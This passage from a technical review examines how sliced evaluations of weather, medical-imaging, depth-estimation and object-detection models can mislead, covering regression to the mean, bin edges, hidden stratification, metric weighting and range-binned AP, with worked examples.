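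This reversal doesn't settle which model is better for a particular user. As Biegert and colleagues point out, the threshold-weighted squared error arguably favours models that learned to minimise squared error. It also penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the prediction and the outcome are equally far from the threshold, whereas a heat warning service may consider misses much worse. When the paper separated how informative the forecasts were from how well calibrated they were, the models were about equally informative about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated every model in the same way, using data from 2020, and found that AI models were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

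Comparing probabilistic forecasts is fairer, because both sides make the same kind of forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of runs showing the range of possible weather. For forecasts three days ahead, the AI systems' probabilities for heat records had Brier scores (mean squared errors of the probabilities) 21% and 24% lower than the ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI system WeatherNext 2.

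Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles did better on heat records, with more mixed results for wind. But in WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts, about 99% of the gain came from cases in which no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms takes skill, but a different skill from predicting the records that do happen. Together, these studies undermine the general claim that AI can't forecast beyond past records, at least for heat.

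Errors in the ground truth can also move cases into or out of a slice. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared two reconstructions of the weather in 2020, ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis. ERA5 contained 7,754 cases of record heat and the operational analysis contained 4,102, but only 2,548 appeared in both. For the ERA5 records, the error two days ahead was 1.42 K for GraphCast and 2.27 K for HRES when measured against ERA5. Measured against the operational analysis, the errors on the same cases were 1.40 K for GraphCast and 0.87 K for HRES. Range bins have the same weakness, since the DIODE pixels that show sky but are labeled with the depth of a branch would fall in a near bin.

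### Why a baseline's worst cases flatter other models

Some papers, particularly in motion forecasting, report results on the hardest 1% or 5% of cases. If a baseline's own errors decide which cases are hardest, the comparison is unfair to the baseline because of regression to the mean. Its errors on those cases are large partly because the cases are hard and partly because it was unlucky, and another model won't share all of that bad luck.

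Suppose two equally good models, A and B, are tested on 1,000 scenes. Each model's error is 1 m when it succeeds and 5 m when it fails. Each has a 50% chance of failing in each of the 100 hard scenes and a 5% chance in each of the 900 easy ones, independently of the other model. Each therefore fails in about 95 scenes and has an average error of 1.38 m.

In the 95 scenes where A failed, A's average error is 5 m because the slice contains only its failures. B fails in about 25 of the 50 hard scenes and 2 of the 45 easy ones, so its average error is 2.15 m. B seems to have cut the error by 57%, although it is no better than A. If the slice had been defined by B's failures, A would have seemed better by the same amount.

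For two equally good models whose errors are linearly related, the expected result is

$$E_B = m + \rho\,(E_A - m)$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the two models' average errors in the selected cases, $m$ is their average error on the whole test set and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. In the example $\rho$ is 0.212, which gives the same 2.15 m. Only if the two models' errors were perfectly correlated would the false improvement disappear.

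Researchers can instead use a third model to choose the scenes. If model C has the same failure rates as A and B and fails independently of them within each group of scenes, both A and B average 2.15 m on the scenes where C fails. This slice is still harder than average, but it favours neither model. C needs to be about equally similar to A and B. An earlier version of A probably shares many of A's weaknesses, so the scenes where it fails would still tend to count against A.

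Using separate data also solves the problem. A team can study A's failures in one set of recordings, notice that many occur when the sun is low, and compare A and B on all the low-sun scenes in another set. If the team makes the comparison on the same recordings that suggested the pattern, part of the false improvement remains.

### Bin edges and intrinsic difficulty

Even with a suitable variable, the result can depend on where one slice ends and the next begins. Suppose a new detector changes the average position error as follows, with negative numbers meaning improvement:

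| Distance | Objects | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 400 | −0.6 m |
| 60–70 m | 300 | −0.2 m |
| 70–80 m | 200 | +0.3 m |
| 80–90 m | 100 | +0.6 m |

A single bin from 50 to 90 m shows an improvement of 0.18 m. Splitting that bin at 70 m shows an improvement of 0.43 m in the nearer half and a worsening of 0.40 m in the farther half.

Narrow bins show more detail but contain fewer cases. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data for 2022, 5,129 cases broke a local heat record, but only 28 broke it by more than two standard deviations of the month's yearly maximum. Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid nearly empty slices, but the farthest distance bin may then stretch from 40 to 80 m and mix very different objects. Bins that widen with distance, such as 10–20, 20–40 and 40–80 m, are often a reasonable compromise.

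Researchers should choose the edges of the slices before they see the results, preferably based on the intended use. For the loaded truck that needs 150 to 200 m to stop, an edge at 150 m makes sense. They can then move the edges to check whether the conclusion changes. Zhang and colleagues did this with their definition of a record. When they replaced calendar months with a 31-day window around each date, the number of heat records fell from 162,751 to 90,471, but HRES still had smaller errors than the AI models.

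A larger error in one slice doesn't by itself show that the model has a defect there. Suppose a model uses the camera described earlier and judges distance from a car's width in the image. If it misjudges that width by one pixel, its distance estimate is wrong by about 0.1 m at 20 m and 11 m at 200 m. Some of the gap between near and far slices is therefore unavoidable. To find out how much, researchers can compare the model with other models, people or the known limits of the sensor on the same slice. If another model does much better on the same far objects with the same sensor, the gap isn't all due to distance.

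### Hidden stratification in chest X-rays

Someone has to think of a slice before making any of these choices. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines groups that nobody had labelled. The best-known case is pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray.

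The researchers tested an existing model on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its labels recorded whether each image showed pneumothorax, but not whether the patient had a drain. While reviewing the model's errors, a radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. A radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set as having a drain or not.

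The paper measures performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected results for patients whose doctors had already found and treated it. The model did worst on the patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis.

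The paper also reports that 90% of the model's positive predictions were correct for cases with a drain, and 60% for cases without. Part of this gap may arise simply because the two groups differ in size. If both groups share the same false alarms and the model finds the same proportion of true cases in each, having a quarter as many true cases would lower the figure from 90% to about 69%. The AUC is better evidence here because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

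*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation of artificial intelligence algorithm performance in basic chest radiography analysis* reports the same weakness in CheXNet, a model for the same 14 findings, on other X-rays. CheXNet did poorly on pneumothorax cases without a drain, and its results improved as the proportion of cases with a drain rose. Because of this mix effect, a hospital could get a better score just by testing on more patients who had already been treated.

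Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried listing and labelling the subgroups in advance. A hip fracture model with an almost perfect AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. This approach works only if the labeller thinks of the right subgroup. Reviewing errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, can reveal an unexpected subgroup, but only if the reviewer notices the pattern.

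Two years later, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, checked a commercial system for the same fault. Seah worked for the system's maker, Annalise.ai, and Oakden-Rayner was a co-author. The system's training labels covered 124 findings, including drains. Three chest radiologists labelled each of the 2,557 X-ray studies in the test set, which included 166 cases of simple pneumothorax (65 without a drain) and 49 of the more dangerous tension pneumothorax (39 without a drain).

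The system had an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax. For each type, the team tested four overlapping subgroups, such as patients without a drain and patients who were not upright. In all eight comparisons, the team could rule out an AUC more than 0.05 below the overall figure. This is good evidence against a fault as large as the one in the CXR14 model, but 0.05 is a wide margin for such an accurate system. If the AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, the chance of ranking a healthy image above a diseased one would rise from 1.9% to 6.9%. The test images also came from the same population as the training images.

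The largest drop was for patients who were lying down or only partly upright. This was the only subgroup without its own training label, which Seah and colleagues treat as circumstantial evidence that detailed labels help. But pneumothorax is also harder to see in these patients and may not be visible at all when they lie flat, so the drop may not show a fault in the system.

### Searching for slices automatically

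Slice discovery methods look for groups of errors without waiting for a person to notice them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, using the k-means algorithm to group pneumothorax images by the list of numbers the model used internally to represent each one. In a group with many errors, only 17% of the images had a drain, compared with 84% in a group with few errors. The same method did not separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

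Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, adds information about the errors and describes each group in words:

1. It converts each image into a list of numbers with CLIP, a model that gives images and matching captions similar numbers.
2. It groups images that look similar to CLIP and also share the same true label and similar model outputs. A group might contain X-rays that all show pneumothorax and that the model calls healthy.
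3. It compares the group's average with the average for the whole class and picks the phrases that best match the difference.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 slices they already knew were weak, and it accurately identified 36% of them. A search that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a model has no weak slices.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that Domino's explanations come from CLIP rather than from the model under test, so the explanations may not give the real cause of the errors. CB-SLICE works only with concept bottleneck models, which first estimate whether an image shows certain concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use those estimates to predict a class, such as melanoma. The method starts with the validation images that the model misclassified.

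The method first looks for the concepts with the most influence on the errors. If the model gives concept $i$ a probability of $\hat c_i$, its score for one image is

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat y)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's original class probabilities, $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ are the probabilities after setting the concept to absent or present, and $D$ measures how much the probabilities changed. CB-SLICE averages each concept's score over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts.

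Next, CB-SLICE groups the images by the model's estimates for these concepts. The training objective favours groups whose members share both the true concepts and the model's estimates of them, so a group might contain dark-skinned patients whose skin the model classified as light. To explain a group, CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time to find which ones most affect whether an image belongs to it. Finally, it ranks groups higher if their members are similar and receive the same wrong class, and ranks very small groups lower.

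Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovers known biases better than earlier methods do. But the design has some weaknesses:

- A concept that the model gets confidently wrong can receive a low score. If the model gives an absent concept a probability of 0.99, the formula gives a weight of only 0.01 to the change that would correct it.
- CB-SLICE can name only the concepts on the model's list. It could not have named chest drains unless someone had already added them.
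- It groups only the errors. If 60% of the errors happened at night, night is a weak slice only if fewer than 60% of all cases were at night, so someone still has to count the correct predictions.

Recovering a known bias also doesn't show that a person could use the output to find an unknown one. Johnson and colleagues tested this more directly in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) by showing 15 people 40 slices from two discovery methods and asking them to work out where an object detector was failing. The methods gave some benefit over a simple baseline, but participants still struggled to turn groups of images into hypotheses. Any hypothesis would also need to be checked on fresh data, because a search for high-error groups favours groups where the model made more errors by chance.

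## Depth estimation: errors by distance

Errors in depth estimation are easy to group by distance, because the evaluation code already has the true distance of every pixel it scores. How much each distance range counts towards the aggregate score depends partly on the metric.

### How each metric weights distance

MAE and RMSE count a 1 m error the same at 10 m and at 200 m, while AbsRel counts it 20 times as much at 10 m. Some papers also measure the error in inverse depth, $1/d$. An error of $e$ metres at a true distance of $d$ then adds about $e/d^2$, so a 1 m error counts 400 times as much at 10 m as at 200 m.

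In practice, errors grow with distance, and for stereo cameras simple geometry gives the rate. A stereo system finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it shifts between them, which is called the disparity. If the focal length is $f$ pixels, the cameras are $B$ metres apart and the disparity is $x$ pixels, then

$$d = \frac{fB}{x} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad e \approx \frac{d^2}{fB}\,\Delta x$$

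where $\Delta x$ is the matching error in pixels. With the same matching error everywhere, the depth error grows with the square of the distance. Here is the result for a focal length of 2,000 pixels, cameras 0.5 m apart and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel:

| | 10 m | 50 m | 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | 100 px | 20 px | 5 px |
| Absolute error | 0.025 m | 0.625 m | 10 m |
| Squared error | 0.0006 m² | 0.39 m² | 100 m² |
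| Relative error | 0.25% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Inverse-depth error | 0.00025 per m | 0.00025 per m | 0.00025 per m |

The relative error also rises with distance here, but much more slowly than the absolute error. All distances contribute equally to AbsRel only when the error is a fixed percentage of the distance.

If 90% of the pixels are at 10 m, 9% at 50 m and 1% at 200 m, the same errors divide up as follows:

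| Share of the total error | 10 m | 50 m | 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE (squared error) | 0.1% | 3% | 97% |
| MAE | 13% | 31% | 56% |
| AbsRel | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| Inverse depth | 90% | 9% | 1% |

The farthest 1% of pixels almost completely determines RMSE but barely affects the inverse-depth measure, so a paper that reports only one of these measures mostly describes accuracy in one part of the scene.

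Unlike the previous metrics, $\delta_1$ counts an error only when it reaches a limit. With a quarter-pixel matching error, every pixel in the example passes, so $\delta_1$ is a perfect 1. With a two-pixel error that always made objects look too far away, every pixel beyond 100 m would fail and every nearer one would still pass.

Because the measures weight distance differently, comparing them can also expose a suspicious result. *Boosting Monocular Metric Depth Estimation via Bokeh Rendering* reports an AbsRel of 0.039 and an RMSE of 0.043 m for its method on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. The model it builds on has 0.047 and 0.180 m. The method's two figures are mathematically possible together only if the typical pixel is about 1.1 m away or nearer, but most of what NYUv2 shows is two or three metres away. One of the two figures is probably wrong or computed in a different way, so the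 76% fall in RMSE, compared with 17% in AbsRel, is weak evidence of a huge improvement on distant pixels.

### Alignment moves the errors

Fitting the predictions to the ground truth before scoring adds another weighting. *OpenDepth* fits a scale and a shift in inverse depth. The true inverse depths at 10, 50 and 200 m are 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005 per metre. If the fitted shift is too high by 0.001 per metre, a perfect prediction of 10 m becomes 9.9 m, one of 50 m becomes 47.6 m, and one of 200 m becomes 167 m. The fit weights these three errors equally because they are the same size in inverse depth. The many near pixels therefore determine the shift, although an error in it changes the depth of far pixels most.

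A fit in metres has the opposite problem. If the shift is wrong by 0.5 m, the error is 3% at 15 m but 50% at 1 m. In *LuMon*, Sekmen, Gunes and colleagues (2026) tested depth models on images from the Moon and from places and simulations that resemble it. They converted inverse-depth outputs to depth, then fitted a scale and a shift to each image by least squares. They point out that such a fit anchors the middle distances, so distortions appear mainly at the near and far ends.

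The results on real photographs from China's Chang'e-3 lunar mission fit this explanation. Depth Anything 3 has an AbsRel of 0.05 overall, but 0.20 on near pixels and 0.14 on far ones. On CHERI, a dark test site built to imitate the Moon, most models have an AbsRel above 1.2 on near pixels, so their average error is larger than the true distance. No model exceeds 0.25 on CHERI's far pixels. Without the alignment, the pattern might look quite different.

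### What an 80 m cap removes

Papers on driving often score only the pixels whose true distance is at most 80 m. *PTC-Depth* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for instance, calls 0 to 80 m the "full range". In the stereo example, this cap would remove 1% of the pixels. RMSE would fall from 1.02 to 0.19 m, MAE from 0.18 to 0.08 m, and AbsRel by 12%. The inverse-depth error would not change. A capped RMSE is therefore not comparable with an uncapped one, even for the same model on the same images.

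Evaluation code often clips the predictions to 80 m as well. If an object is 70 m away and the model predicts 300 m, the recorded error is 10 m instead of 230 m. With clipping, any overestimate for an object between 64 and 80 m away also passes $\delta_1$, because the clipped prediction is at most 80 m, which is less than 1.25 times the true distance.

The cap's effect depends on the dataset. Ghilotti and colleagues put KITTI's effective range at 70 m, so the 80 m cap removes little ground truth there. In their own dataset, the cap would remove most of the second range bin and all of the third and fourth.

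### TruckDrive

Ghilotti and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, recorded the TruckDrive dataset from a semi-truck in eight US states over two years. The dataset has 3,828 sequences of 15 to 25 seconds, of which 3,244 show highways. The truck carried 37 sensors, including seven lidars with a range of 400 m and a pair of forward-facing stereo cameras 1.57 m apart. Annotators labelled about 165,000 frames, 140,000 for training and 25,000 for validation.

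A single lidar scan contains few distant points, so the team built denser ground truth in several steps:

1. They combined lidar points from many moments in each recording. The long-range lidars also measure speed, which let the team leave out moving objects at this stage.
2. They projected the combined points into each camera frame and added the moving objects back where they were at that moment.
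3. They removed points that something nearer would hide from the camera.
4. They used the predictions of several existing depth models to make the result more consistent over time.

Combining scans can extend the ground truth beyond 400 m, because the truck later drives closer to things that were out of range. If the depth models used in the last step make the same mistakes as the models under test, the ground truth may contain some of those mistakes, and the measured errors will be too small.

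The team trained every model on TruckDrive. They reported MAE in four range bins because they considered disparity and relative errors biased towards near range and hard to interpret at different distances. The table gives MAE in metres and, if the team reported it, AbsRel over all distances.

| Input | Model | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | 250–1000 m | AbsRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cameras together | R3D3 | 8.0 | 25.4 | 74.0 | 181.2 | 0.30 |
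| | MapAnything | 5.1 | 16.7 | 39.2 | 121.2 | 0.19 |
| Stereo pair | NMRF | 3.4 | 9.1 | 20.9 | 40.9 | |
| | MonSter++ | 4.4 | 9.2 | 21.4 | 62.2 | |
| | BridgeDepth | 2.5 | 8.3 | 20.2 | 69.1 | |
| One image, from any of the five cameras | ZoeDepth | 4.8 | 17.6 | 44.0 | 114.3 | 0.16 |
| | Metric3Dv2 | 4.7 | 15.3 | 42.1 | 144.5 | 0.17 |
| | UniDepthV2 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 28.6 | 103.9 | 0.14 |
| One image, from the left stereo camera | ZoeDepth | 4.2 | 15.8 | 45.6 | 133.8 | 0.20 |
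| | Metric3Dv2 | 3.3 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 94.5 | 0.14 |
| | UniDepthV2 | 2.7 | 10.6 | 28.4 | 102.6 | 0.13 |

With the left stereo camera, UniDepthV2 has a slightly better AbsRel than Metric3Dv2, and its error is 17% to 19% lower in the first two distance bins. Beyond 150 m, Metric3Dv2 has the lower error, by 3% in the third bin and 8% in the last. A truck developer who chose by AbsRel would pick UniDepthV2, which is less accurate at the distances where a loaded truck has to start braking.

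This reversal is fairly weak evidence about the two models, though. When the team trained and tested them on images from the five surround cameras, UniDepthV2 was far ahead in every bin, including the last two. The table has no error bars, so a 3% difference could easily be noise. It also doesn't show whether the predictions were too near or too far. Binning by true distance favours models that exaggerate distance (see the previous section), so Metric3Dv2's lead could partly come from larger predictions.

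The stereo results contain a much larger reversal. BridgeDepth's error is 0.7 to 0.9 m lower than NMRF's in each of the first three bins but 28 m higher in the last. The paper doesn't give the number of pixels in each bin, but these errors imply that NMRF would have the lower overall MAE if more than 3% of the pixels were beyond 250 m, and BridgeDepth would if fewer than 2.4% were. The choice of cap or the amount of open road in the test set could easily change which model ranks first.

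The ranking of stereo and single-image methods also changes with distance. Within 50 m, UniDepthV2 beats two of the three stereo methods using only the left image. Beyond 250 m, all three stereo methods have smaller errors than every single-image model.

Ghilotti and colleagues conclude that existing methods break down at long range, and their detection results also get worse with distance. Depth errors grow faster in metres than as a percentage of distance. Dividing UniDepthV2's left-camera errors by the midpoint of each distance bin gives about 11% at 25 m, 11% at 100 m and 14% at 200 m. These percentages are rough because the pixels' depths aren't necessarily centred in the bins.

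BridgeDepth's error grows about eightfold between the first and third bins, also far less than the 64-fold growth the square law would give. The square law assumes small matching errors, but for the three stereo methods, 22% to 29% of pixels are outliers, with disparity errors of at least 3 pixels and 5%. These large mismatches probably account for much of the error at short range.

The errors are still very large in practical terms. If distances in the third bin were spread evenly, guessing 200 m for every pixel in it would give an average error of 25 m. Only the stereo methods beat that figure, though the models have the harder task of estimating distance without being given the bin.

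### Two papers that split their own results

PTC-Depth is a method for robots and vehicles that have a camera and know how far they have moved. It starts with Depth Anything V2, which in its basic form predicts relative depth without a scale. It then tracks how points shift in the image from one frame to the next and uses the distance travelled, from wheel sensors or GPS, to work out the scale. Han and colleagues compared it with a version of Depth Anything V2 trained to predict metres directly. These are the AbsRel scores on colour images:

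| Dataset | Model | 0–80 m | 0–20 m | 20–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | PTC-Depth | 0.137 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| | Depth Anything V2 | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.182 |
| TartanAir (synthetic) | PTC-Depth | 0.427 | 0.339 | 0.415 |
| | Depth Anything V2 | 0.513 | 0.647 | 0.271 |
| Roadside | PTC-Depth | 0.309 | 0.165 | 0.570 |
| | Depth Anything V2 | 0.494 | 0.508 | 0.244 |
| Forest | PTC-Depth | 0.480 | 0.304 | 0.780 |
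| | Depth Anything V2 | 0.418 | 0.435 | 0.214 |

PTC-Depth wins on all four datasets within 20 m and loses on all four beyond it. Over the full range it wins on three, so a reader who saw only the full-range results would probably choose it for any distance.

The reversal has a good physical explanation, which Han and colleagues also give. Two frames from a moving camera work like a stereo pair separated by the distance the camera travelled between them. Faraway points hardly shift between the frames, so a small tracking error causes a large depth error. On KITTI and TartanAir, however, PTC-Depth still has the better $\delta_1$ beyond 20 m, meaning that more of its pixels are within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, but its errors on the rest are large enough to make its average error worse.

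The full-range AbsRel isn't a simple weighted average of the near and far values. For six of the 16 combinations of model and dataset in the full comparison, including PTC-Depth on TartanAir, it lies outside the interval between them. This can't happen if all three scores pool the same pixels, but it can if the code averages within each frame first. TruckDrive's stereo results show a similar mismatch. MonSter++ has 29.1% outliers overall but only 26.1% on the background and 23.9% on foreground objects. Readers can't work out from tables like these how much weight each slice has in the overall score.

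*LuMon* has an even clearer example of an average hiding a difference between models. One of its datasets, Etna-LRNT, shows volcanic ground on Mount Etna at distances up to 15 m. MoGe-2 and DepthAnything-AC both have an AbsRel of 0.05 on the whole dataset and on near pixels. On far pixels, DepthAnything-AC has 0.06 and MoGe-2 has 0.56. Sekmen and colleagues describe most models' performance on this dataset as near-perfect, which is true of the averages.

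### Failures concentrated in a few images

Range bins pool pixels from many images, so they can't show whether a model is slightly wrong in every image or badly wrong in a few. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) studies this question by testing 11 recent architectures that predict depth in metres from one image. Seven can run with or without the camera's true focal length and related data, and the other four need them, which makes 18 evaluations. The test images were 4,406 photographs of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes from seven public datasets, all with ground truth that doesn't depend on any of the tested models.

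An image counts as a failure if its $\delta_1$ is below 0.5, meaning that the model predicts fewer than half of the valid pixels to within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. With the camera data, the model MoGe-3 has nearly the same average $\delta_1$ on KITTI (0.926) and ETH3D (0.927), a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, but it fails on 0.3% of the KITTI images and 5.5% of the ETH3D images. Since each failed image falls at least 0.5 short of a perfect score, failures account for at least 38% of the average shortfall on ETH3D, compared with at most 4% on KITTI.

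MoGe-3 with camera data also had the lowest failure rate of the 18 evaluations, averaging 7.7% over the seven datasets. The 95% interval, from 4.4% to 11.3%, is too wide to determine which of the leading models is the most reliable. Depth Pro without camera data had the highest rate, at 44.0%. Only 13 of the 4,406 images failed in all 18 evaluations.

Jiang and colleagues separated errors in scale from errors in structure. For each image, they took the ratio of true to predicted depth at every valid pixel and multiplied the whole prediction by the median ratio. This corrects a prediction that has the right shape but the wrong size. Of the 15,085 failures, 78.8% were wrong only in scale, meaning that at least 90% of the pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth after the correction. The correction raised 98.3% of the failures above the failure threshold.

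These percentages partly reflect the definition of failure. If a model gets the shape exactly right but makes everything 26% too large, every pixel counts as wrong and $\delta_1$ drops from 1 to 0. An error in shape counts as a failure only if it affects half the image. The team therefore also split the logarithmic error on the failed images into scale and structure, without a cut-off for good structure, and scale accounted for 93% of the error. The correction uses the ground truth for the whole image, so it gives an upper limit on what a real system could gain from knowing, for example, the length of one object in view.

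This result also affects how to read tables like TruckDrive's. A model that makes a whole scene 30% too large is off by 3 m at 10 m and by 60 m at 200 m, so its MAE rises steeply with distance even though its percentage error stays the same. UniDepthV2's fairly steady percentage error on TruckDrive is consistent with this pattern, but confirming it would require scale-corrected results for each distance bin. Scale also explains fewer failures on some datasets than on others. On KITTI, 95% of the failures were wrong in scale alone, compared with only 52% on the driving dataset DDAD.

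Some scale errors are so regular that a single correction would remove them. Metric3D-v2 has a $\delta_1$ of only 0.02 on DIODE, because it makes nearly every scene about 1.5 times too large. MoGe-2 with camera data has almost no average bias on the same dataset because its overestimates and underestimates cancel, but it fails on 19.1% of the images.

### Images that most models get wrong

For each image, Jiang and colleagues also counted how many of the 11 architectures failed when given the camera data. At least six failed on each of 387 images, which make up 7.3% of the data when all datasets are weighted equally. These images account for 38% to 46% of the $\delta_1$ shortfall of the six best models.

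That comparison is circular, because the models' own failures helped to select the images. The team therefore repeated it for each model, using only failures by unrelated architectures to choose the same number of images. This small set of images that are hard for most models still accounted for 34% to 40% of the best models' error, compared with 14% to 18% for random images from the same datasets.

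Of the 387 images, 218 come from HAMMER, a dataset of tabletop scenes, and 157 from DIODE. A robot arm recorded most of the HAMMER scenes twice along the same path, once with objects on the table and once without. In 371 matched pairs, the average failure rate was 49% for the empty table and 30% with objects. The objects reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 models. A cup or a bottle gives a better clue to its size than an empty table or a bare wall does. Some of the worst failures in the study therefore happen at very short range, where depth models normally get their best results when errors are grouped by distance.

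The 387 images aren't independent, because 90% of them come from nine recorded scenes and neighbouring images in a scene look alike. The 11 architectures aren't independent either, since four of them compute the final geometry the same way. When the team grouped related models into six families and required at least four families to fail on an image, 206 of the 218 HAMMER images remained, but only 95 of the 157 from DIODE. The finding that models fail together is therefore much more secure for HAMMER than for DIODE.

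### Why $\delta_1$ and AbsRel rank models differently

When Jiang and colleagues removed the 387 images, the ranking by $\delta_1$ hardly changed. Two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. The ranking by AbsRel changed for nine of the 11 models:

| Model | AbsRel, all images | Rank | AbsRel without the 387 images | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricAnything-DepthMap | 0.126 | 1 | 0.126 | 7 |
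| DA3METRIC | 0.128 | 2 | 0.103 | 4 |
| MoGe-3 | 0.131 | 3 | 0.098 | 2 |
| MoGe-2 | 0.136 | 5 | 0.097 | 1 |

One image can lower a model's $\delta_1$ total by at most 1, but there is no limit to how much it can add to the AbsRel total. Suppose three models get the shape of an empty table right but make it 1.3, 2 and 4 times too far away. All three have a $\delta_1$ of 0 on that image, so it doesn't separate them, but their AbsRel scores are 0.3, 1.0 and 3.0. A typical good image has an AbsRel of perhaps 0.05, so the third model's error on this image equals its total error on 60 good ones. The ranking by $\delta_1$ therefore depends mostly on images where some models succeed and others fail, while the ranking by AbsRel depends heavily on how badly each model does on the hardest images.

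Results in other papers show the same difference between $\delta_1$ and AbsRel. On the Etna-LRNT images, Depth Pro has a $\delta_1$ of 0.73 and an AbsRel of 241.71. Sekmen and colleagues traced the problem to black borders left by their image processing, and cropping the borders restored the model's performance. On Sintel, an animated film, *Boosting Monocular Metric Depth Estimation via Bokeh Rendering* reports that its method reduced Depth Anything V2's AbsRel from 0.569 to 0.413, while $\delta_1$ rose only from 0.538 to 0.542. The method must have achieved most of that gain by shrinking large errors, because hardly any additional pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

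A better AbsRel on the hardest images doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at estimating their depth. MetricAnything-DepthMap is the only one of the 11 models that tends to underestimate depth on HAMMER; the others mostly overestimate it. It succeeded on 154 of the 165 HAMMER images that at least nine architectures got wrong, but on only 73% of HAMMER overall. Adding objects to the table helped every other model but slightly increased this one's scale error. It probably ranks first in AbsRel largely because its bias suits empty tables.

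MoGe-2's first place without those images is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues took their datasets and most of their procedure from the MoGe-2 paper and acknowledge that this may favour the MoGe models. They didn't check the ground truth themselves, and in DIODE's outdoor images it can cover as little as 4% of the pixels. Five of the other architectures had DDAD in their training data, although the team's conclusions stayed the same without that dataset. A handful of new recordings could easily change the order again, because the leading models are so close and so much of the AbsRel difference comes from a few scenes.

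## Object detection: scores by distance

Detection scores are harder to split by distance than depth errors are. A false positive matches no real object, so it has no true distance, and AP depends on the ranking of all the boxes.

### AP within a range bin

To score a detector on objects 50 to 100 m away, for example, evaluation code typically does the following for each class:

1. It keeps the labelled objects whose true distance is between 50 and 100 m.
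2. It decides which of the detector's boxes belong to the bin.
3. It goes through those boxes from most to least confident and matches each one to a labelled object that is close enough and doesn't have a match yet. A box without a match is false.
4. It computes AP from these matches, measuring recall against the bin's labelled objects only.

A distance bin's mAP is usually averaged only over classes that have labelled objects in that bin, so the mAPs of two bins may cover different classes.

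The bin APs don't average to the overall AP, because step 3 ranks only the boxes in one bin, while the overall AP ranks all the boxes in a single list. Here is a test set with two near cars and two far ones. Two detectors each output six boxes, with the same six confidences:

| Confidence | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | far, hit | near, hit |
| 0.90 | far, hit | far, hit |
| 0.80 | far, false | near, false |
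| 0.75 | far, false | near, hit |
| 0.60 | near, hit | far, false |
| 0.55 | near, hit | far, hit |

| | Near AP | Far AP | Overall AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Detector B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Detector A has a perfect AP in both bins because its false boxes rank below every hit in their own bin. But in the overall list, its two false far boxes rank above its hits on both near cars, so detector B has the higher overall AP even though its AP is lower in both bins. Lowering the confidence of all detector A's far boxes by 0.45 would raise its overall AP to 1.00 without changing its AP in either bin.

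Such a reversal can't happen with MAE or AbsRel on a single test set. Whether detector A's problem matters depends on how the vehicle uses the boxes. If the vehicle applies a confidence limit of 0.7 at every distance, it will brake for two cars that don't exist and ignore two nearby cars. If it uses a separate limit for each distance, detector A is the better choice.

### False boxes and bin edges

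The simplest rule for step 2 is to sort every box by its own distance before matching. NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026), which introduces a camera model for driving, applies this rule by filtering the predicted and true box centres independently for each distance interval. A false box therefore counts against the interval in which the model placed it.

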